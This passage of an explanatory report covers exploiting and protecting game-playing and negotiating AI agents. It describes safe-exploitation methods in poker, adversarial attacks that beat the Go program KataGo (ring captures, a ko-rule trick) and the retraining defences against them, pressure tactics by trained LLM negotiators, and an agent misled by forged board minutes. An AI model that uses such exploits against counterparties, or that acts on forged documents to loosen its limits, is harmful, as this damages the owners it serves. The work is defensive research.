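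Next, the exploiter solves for a restricted response and calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from it. If that is more than 0.15 chips per hand, the exploiter discards the strategy and uses a lower p. If the strategy passes, the exploiter can try up to two higher values of p. It repeats this six times in an 800-hand match. The check doesn't use the model of the opponent, so if the model is wrong, the exploiter can miss an opportunity, but its average loss can't exceed the limit.

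Li and Huang tested this against 24 opponents. Half played the equilibrium except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half deviated slightly from it everywhere. The table compares average gains in the final fifth of each match. In each hand, the mixture has an equal chance of playing the equilibrium or a best response to the same cautious model.

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability | Opponents exploited |
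|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 | 24 |
| Coin-flip mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 | 13 |
| Confidence-scheduled response | 0.209 | 0.150 | 13 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 13 |
| Full best response once tests show a profit | 0.034 | Not checked | 11 |

The confidence-scheduled method earned almost as much as the mixture and was less than a tenth as exploitable. The mixture is dangerous because a best response to a nearly perfect player is still an extreme strategy, and playing it half the time carries half its risk.

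The fixed restricted response came close on both measures, so most of the safety seems to come from the restricted response itself. The check mainly provides assurance that the exploiter has stayed within its limit. In a smaller test, a fixed restricted response at p = 0.7 exceeded that limit, with an exploitability of 0.248, and an exploiter that didn't check would not have detected this.

The method earned only 18% of what perfect knowledge would have earned, mostly because the exploiter knew too little. The mixture earned 0.227 by playing a best response to the cautious model half the time, so playing it every time would have earned about 0.45. The exploiter could not have earned the other 0.7 or so without a better model, however much risk it accepted.

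### A decoy, and habits too small to confirm

Li and Huang also built an opponent that baits the exploiter with an obvious bias. Once the exploiter departs from equilibrium, the opponent switches to the best response against the exploiter's new strategy. The confidence-scheduled exploiter lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match. The same system without a risk limit lost an average of 1.25 per hand, and more than 3 on some hands. It lost 1.79 per hand to a different opponent that played the best response to it from the start.

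We can estimate from these results how common traps would have to be for exploitation to lose money. We assume, pessimistically, that an exploiter loses its full exploitability on every hand against a trap. The confidence-scheduled method, with a gain of 0.209 and a risk of 0.15, then still makes money on average unless more than 58% of opponents are traps. The mixture starts losing money once 10% of opponents are traps.

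However, the limit applies to each hand, so an opponent could keep taking up to 0.15 chips per hand until the exploiter changed its strategy. By contrast, an exploiter that risks only past winnings has a cap on its total loss.

Caution also means forgoing some winnings. In the main experiment, the method departed from equilibrium against only two of the 12 opponents with many small deviations, although a best response would have earned between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand from each of them. Confirming that an opponent folds 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match gave only 40 to 155 for each type of situation. The simple formula for measuring one frequency gives a requirement of only about 120. The stricter test needs more because it covers 30 frequencies at once and allows for repeated checks.

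Longer matches helped, with a statistical test better suited to them. The method acted against one of the 12 opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. It never confirmed a habit in the other five. In a ten-card version of the game, it confirmed habits in none of the 12 opponents in 800 hands, one in 2,400 and four in 5,000. Even after 5,000 hands, it was earning 0.007 chips per hand, when a best response would have earned 0.38.

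A large mistake can also go unconfirmed if it comes up rarely. Three opponents in the ten-card game made serious mistakes in one uncommon situation. A best response could gain at least 1.30 chips per hand from these mistakes, but the method earned nothing from any of the three opponents in 800 hands.

An agent whose habits are small or rarely visible therefore has some protection against a cautious exploiter. The protection is much weaker against a counterparty with gray-box access, which can put a copy of the agent in the situations that reveal its habits as often as it likes. Less cautious exploiters, such as StratFormer and AlphaExploitem, might also act sooner because they adapt without first checking their worst case.

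### Why larger games are harder

The check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc because a computer can work through the whole game. No-limit hold'em is far too large for that. Local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability, but a safety limit needs proof that no opponent can win more than a certain amount. Li and Huang leave this problem to future work.

Exploiters in large games also lack an exact equilibrium to fall back on. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the exploiter's existing approximate equilibrium, and guarantee that adapting won't lower that payoff. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting not make a program more exploitable. This standard is practical, but it guarantees little if the original program is weak. Slumbot, for example, could already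 lose over 4,000 mbb/g to an opponent that knew its probabilities.

Computing a restricted response is less of an obstacle. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot computed one for limit hold'em by sampling parts of the game (*Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, 2014). Other programs look only a few moves ahead during play, as DeepStack does. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested such a program in Leduc. At p = 0.5, its exploitability rarely reached a tenth of its gain, but against opponents close to equilibrium its exploitability sometimes exceeded its gain. The same tests included the search method from *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which stayed so close to equilibrium that it hardly exploited any opponent.

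Programs that look only a few moves ahead usually assume perfect play after that, so they miss mistakes the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues' program instead uses its model of the opponent to predict the rest of the game. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the exploiter's gains against opponents whose mistakes came late.

### Why a worst-case limit does little in bargaining

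In bargaining, the worst case is that the other side refuses every offer. In the game of splitting 100 units at a cost of 30 each, a player could therefore demand 95 units every time without making its worst case worse. A limit on exploitability wouldn't stop it from asking for too much.

A counterparty that exploits a target based on a wrong model can lose the ordinary deal it could have had. Suppose it believes that the target will accept 35 units. Demanding the other 65 gives the counterparty a surplus of 35 if the model is right and nothing if the target walks away, while an even split would have given it 20. The demand is the better choice only if the counterparty is more than 57% sure of its model.

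Equilibrium play isn't a safe fallback here either. Suppose two players name their demands at the same time, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. One player asking for 60 and the other for 40 is an equilibrium, whichever player gets the 60. If each follows the equilibrium that favours it, both ask for 60 and neither gets anything.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes that an agent assume its opponent tries to hurt it with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. The paper's example is Chicken, where two drivers head for a narrow bridge and crash unless one swerves. With the paper's payoffs, a driver should swerve 90% of the time if the chance of a hostile opponent is below 10%, and always swerve if it is higher. The same approach can use a model of the opponent in place of the hostile player, which extends restricted responses to games where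 both sides can gain. But computing the answer is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) offers another method for games where both sides can gain, which weighs the agent's confidence in its prediction against a chosen safety margin.

These methods need a list of possible moves and payoffs, and a negotiation between language models has no such list because either side can write anything. When Wang and colleagues searched for prompts in the splitting game, they looked only at average profit against one fixed target. A counterparty could roughly estimate its risk by trying the winning prompt on other agents, much as Johanson and colleagues played their poker strategies against other programs. That would show how the prompt does against ordinary opponents,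 but probably not against one that had prepared for it.

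## Defences by retraining, fixed limits and commitment

An owner who finds that someone is exploiting an agent can retrain it on the games or deals it lost. The most thorough test of this defence has been in Go, which ought to be an easy case. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human in ordinary games, its opponents can only place stones or pass, and its developer knew exactly which attack to stop.

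*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences against the cyclic attack, in which the attacker captures a ring of stones belonging to the Go program KataGo. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developer had retrained the program on positions from the attack. For the second, the team alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, the team built a Go program around a different type of neural network.

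The original attacker won few or no games against the defended programs. The team then trained new attackers with the same gray-box access, and the table shows their results. The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

| Defended program | Program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the program's |
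|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Retraining on positions from the attack

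Since December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, has trained the program partly on self-play games that start from positions where the cyclic attack is under way. These made up about 0.1% of self-play games at first, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as people playing online found new ways to set up the attack and Wu added them to the training.

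The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker, but with further training the attacker learned to beat each new version. In February 2024 Wu added positions from two attacks that Tseng and colleagues had found. Tseng's group then produced another attacker, which beat the May 2024 version by building a larger, longer ring. They tested no newer version, so later training may have helped more.

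One of the new attacks used Go's ban on recreating an earlier position of the whole board, rather than a ring. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had been effectively dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

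An amateur can easily stop the ring attacks by capturing the small cluster inside the ring before the attacker finishes surrounding the ring. Tseng and colleagues say this works virtually every time. Retraining seems to have taught KataGo to handle particular rings but not this general defence.

Retraining KataGo increased the compute needed for strong attacks, as FAR AI notes in *Beyond the Board*. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attackers that beat the December 2023 and May 2024 versions of KataGo at that setting took 4,476 and 3,671 GPU-days and won less often. The attack without a ring took only 1,865 GPU-days, but it is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

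### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu mainly wants a strong Go program, so he spends little of its training on defence. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The team then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo.

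In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the final attacker, which trained longer than the others, could beat every version of KataGo, including the last.

The team also trained an attacker without access to the intermediate versions, which an outsider wouldn't have. It started from an early attacker that didn't use rings, but it still learned a ring attack. This is the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defended program's training computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. Extra search therefore protects the program from an attacker trained with little computation, but the one trained with the most still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

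The defence made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended version from 2022 won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds.

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. This is good news for an owner who watches for attacks, because blocking an exploit is cheap once someone else has paid to find it. A counterparty profits from a new exploit only if

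gain per deal × number of deals before the owner reacts > cost of finding the exploit

The Norwegian traders, for example, had months.

### A different type of network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. Wu suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudges large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

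The original attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although amateurs easily beat that attacker. With further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further-trained attacker used far more computation than the transformer, largely because the team had trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a program that combines a transformer with a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

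Researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that tries to capture a ring of stones, so it can misjudge rings for years without losing games because of it.

### Training against a population of exploiters

If self-play is the cause, a program needs opponents that play differently from itself. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league of programs. The main programs trained against the whole league, including saved copies of past members, and played more often against those that tended to beat them. Other programs, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank.

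A related method, policy-space response oracles, also saves every policy it trains. In each round it calculates an equilibrium for players who can choose only among the saved policies, then trains a best response to that equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the first saved policy always plays rock. The best response is paper. If players can choose only rock or paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three saved, the equilibrium is an even mix, which no response can beat, so the process stops. An agent that trained only against its latest opponent would cycle through the three moves forever.

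In the nine rounds of Go training, the training data already included games against all the earlier attackers, so KataGo didn't forget them. But each attacker developed from the previous one, and they all used rings. Training against a population of exploiters would probably help only if they differed more than these attackers did. Tseng and colleagues consider the approach promising but didn't test it. They also mention DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that trains towards an approximate equilibrium.

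AlphaStar earned its rank against human players, who hadn't trained against a copy of the final version, so the rank is not enough to show how well league training protects a program.

### Negotiators trained by reinforcement learning

Training for profit can also make a negotiator less likely to give in to pressure. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against sellers instructed to beg, to insult and threaten, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table shows each buyer's average reward (its share of the surplus, less penalties).

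| Seller's behaviour | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Refusing nearly every offer | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer did best against every seller. The lower rewards don't prove that insults worked on the buyers, since a seller told to be aggressive may also concede less. The researchers also wrote the sellers' instructions in advance and didn't adapt them to the buyer, so a seller trained specifically against the trained buyer would be a harder test.

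A later experiment by the same team comes close to that. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller against frozen copies of the buyer. The seller bargained privately with three copies at a time, each with a different hidden budget, and could send seven messages in total. On completed deals, it captured 70% of the gap between its cost and the list price. GPT-5.1 captured 18% in the same role, and the seller's model captured 5% before training.

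In one example, the seller had a cost of $18.75 and kept insisting on the list price of $34.99. The buyer with the largest budget, $38.37, raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller gained $13.75 and the buyer $5.87. Against the seller it had trained with, the same buyer had captured 84% of the surplus on completed deals.

The team doesn't present this as an attack. The seller's advantage came partly from choosing the right buyer. The seller sold to the buyer with the largest budget in 99.5% of its deals, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1. The software also made every buyer open with an offer of 25% to 30% of the list price, which replaced part of the strategy the buyer had learned.

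In a further test, the seller faced five versions of the buyer, taken from three stages of the buyer's training. These buyers chose their own opening offers. On completed deals, the seller captured 77% of the gap and GPT-5.1 captured 42%, although GPT-5.1 completed more deals (95% against 71%). The seller's methods therefore work on slightly different versions of the buyer. Without a test against unrelated buyers, it is hard to say how much of the seller's success came from this buyer's habits.

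Reinforcement learning can also make an agent easier to exploit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a small Qwen3 model first trained to imitate another model's negotiations. This raised its share of the surplus from 22% to 41% when it bought from GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then lowered that share to 20%.

The researchers also had the model sell to o3-mini when no price suited both sides. The model agreed to a loss-making deal in 4% of these negotiations before any training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

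The researchers blame the reward. The model's reward for the outcome of a negotiation was positive for a profitable deal and zero for either walking away or accepting a loss, so training pushed it towards closing deals of any kind. Liu and colleagues instead gave their buyer a penalty of −1 whenever it offered more than its budget. The buyer exceeded its budget in 10% of negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards.

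### Limits enforced outside the model

Tseng and colleagues argue that if training can't make a program robust in Go, making one robust in open-ended applications will be even harder. But a negotiating agent, unlike a Go program, can defend itself by refusing a deal, and its owner can use ordinary software to make sure it refuses bad ones.

An instruction in the prompt is a weaker safeguard, even for capable models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also reports a tournament in which OpenAI's o3 bought from other models. In negotiations where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% of the time. o3 almost never made a loss itself, so it profited from these mistakes.

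Software that blocks any sale below the reservation price would have prevented all of these losses, whatever the agent had agreed to, but it wouldn't ensure a good price. In the splitting game, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 of the 100 units when each side had a cost of 30. If software had rejected any share below 30, the opponent could still have demanded 70. GPT-OSS-120B would then have broken even, and the opponent would have gained 40, twice its gain from an even split.

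Software enforced a fixed limit for the seller in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, but the trained buyer still took most of the surplus.

The owner can set the limit higher. If the target in the splitting game never accepts less than 45 units, it gains at least 15 from every deal, and the opponent gains at most 25. But the higher limit also rules out some worthwhile deals. An opponent with a cost of 60 would profit from any share above 60, which would leave the target up to 40 units and a gain of up to 10.

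A limit also has to cover everything of value in the deal. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, for example, a seller with a firm minimum price could still have given away the warranty and accessories. To prevent this, the software would need to value the whole package.

The counterparty may also discover the limit. Suppose a buyer raises its offer by $1 at a time, and the seller's agent accepts the first offer that the software allows. The buyer then pays the reservation price without having been told what it was. The owner can make this harder by giving the agent a target price above the limit and ending the talks after a few low offers.

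Finally, the agent must not be able to change the limit. A minimum price in the payment system would have protected Claudius's vending machine, but not if Claudius could have lowered it after reading the forged board minutes.

### Checking messages before delivery

Software can check the negotiation as well as the final deal. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) placed a program between two agents to compare each message with a written protocol before delivering it. If a message breaks a rule, for instance by giving the wrong turn number, the program returns it to the sender. If an offer is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program delivers it but flags it as a possible unintended concession. The design builds on Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced for messages between agents. Agent2Agent doesn't cover whether the resulting deals are good.

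In Albayaydh and Zhao's main test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods, A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Splitting both goods evenly gives a combined 300 points, while giving each agent the good it prefers gives 400. The test included 30 negotiations per condition with each of two Llama models.

All negotiations succeeded with a protocol, compared with about 97% for the smaller model and 93% for the larger model without one. As a share of the maximum, the average result of a successful negotiation with the smaller model was 75% without a protocol, 76% with one and 78% when the program also checked messages. For the larger model, the figures were 76%, 84% and 83%.

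The checks therefore added little to the average, but they made the smaller model's results more consistent, cutting the standard deviation from 15 to 8 percentage points. The larger model's standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could be chance.

Neither agent was trying to exploit the other, so these trials don't measure protection against exploitation. In principle, a protocol should help most against an opponent that invents rules, as the optimised opponent did in the splitting game, because the software decides which offers are valid. A protocol that allowed only numbers would also prevent false claims. But the seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained made its buyer lose money mainly through its prices, which the software would accept unless it also enforced the buyer's limit.

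A protocol can also change how much an agent loses by being predictable. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Albayaydh and Zhao tested one in which the item was worth 40, 65 and 90 to three bidders. The third bidder's best policy is to bid exactly 90, and it pays 65 if the others also bid their true values. A rival that expects the bid of 90 can't profit by outbidding it, because the rival would pay 90 for an item worth at most 65 to it.

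However, the auctioneer could profit by adding a fake bid of 89. The protocol hides bids from other bidders until the auction closes and prevents late changes by making each bidder commit to its bid in coded form. Neither measure stops an auctioneer who has used a copy of the agent to learn what it will bid.

The larger Llama model bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller one bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, so a good mechanism doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the best policy.

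### Randomised play

Language models are bad at choosing moves at random with the right probabilities. An agent that needs to play a mixed equilibrium strategy is therefore safer if separate software draws its moves, using random numbers that a copy of the agent can't reproduce.

An owner who knows the equilibrium can also reduce a bias without retraining the agent. Take the player who chooses rock 40% of the time and loses up to 0.1 per round. If software replaces the player's choice with an even mix in a fraction q of rounds, the most a counterparty can earn is

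(1 − q) × 0.1

With q at one half, the agent plays rock 36.7% of the time and loses at most 0.05 per round.

Randomising moves according to an equilibrium strategy requires a known equilibrium, which is rarely available outside small games. It would also do little for the Go program KataGo, which misjudges the position when a ring of its stones is threatened. Choosing at random among the moves it rates highly won't help if all of them ignore the threat.

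### When it pays to be predictable

In bargaining, an agent can gain from being predictable if what the counterparty predicts is a refusal. Suppose a seller has a cost of 40 and faces buyers whose values are spread evenly from 40 to 80. The seller's agent never sells below a fixed floor. The buyers know the floor and bargain well enough to pay no more than that. The seller's average gain per buyer is

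(floor − 40) × (80 − floor) / 40

The first factor is the profit on each sale, and the rest is the fraction of buyers willing to pay the floor.

| Floor | Buyers who buy | Seller's average gain per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 87.5% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 10 |
| 70 | 25% | 7.5 |

A floor of 60 loses half the sales but earns more than twice as much as selling to everyone willing to pay 45. It also prevents some sales that would have benefited both sides, because buyers who value the item at between 40 and 60 go without it even though it is worth more to them than it costs the seller.

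Choosing the floor at random to keep it secret would be worse for the seller. Suppose the agent draws a new floor between 40 and 80 for each buyer, and that the buyer knows this and makes a single offer. The buyer does best by offering halfway between 40 and its own value, and the seller gains only 3.3 on average. The economists John Riley and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1983 that, under assumptions this example meets, a seller who can commit does best by offering every buyer the same firm price.

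That result assumes buyers who respond optimally, and today's agents often don't. In the tournament with o3, sellers could find out how much each buyer would pay by starting high and conceding gradually. o3 opened at about three times its cost and captured 74% of the available surplus, after allowing for failed deals. The best fixed floor in the example captures half. A firm price therefore suits a seller facing skilled or specially trained buyers, but haggling can earn more from weak ones.

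Liu and colleagues' trained buyer earned little from the seller that refused nearly every offer, which is some evidence that firmness works against an opponent trained for profit.

The floor works only if buyers believe in it. If a buyer refuses to pay 60, a human seller may be tempted to accept 50 rather than lose the sale. Once buyers expect this, even those willing to pay 60 will wait, and the seller's average gain drops to 7.5. Software with a fixed floor won't make this concession, and a buyer with a copy of the complete agent can confirm that it never accepts less. A copy of the underlying model isn't enough, because the floor is part of the owner's private settings. The owner would have to publish the floor or let buyers test the agent, and could still change the floor later.

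A firm floor can also be a mistake. If the buyers' values only go up to 60, a seller with a floor of 60 sells almost nothing, and if a rival offers the same item at 55, it sells nothing. Buyers can also commit to a limit. If a buyer who values the item at 80 uses an agent that never pays more than 50, the agent will never reach a deal with a seller whose floor is 60, and the buyer and seller lose a surplus of 40.
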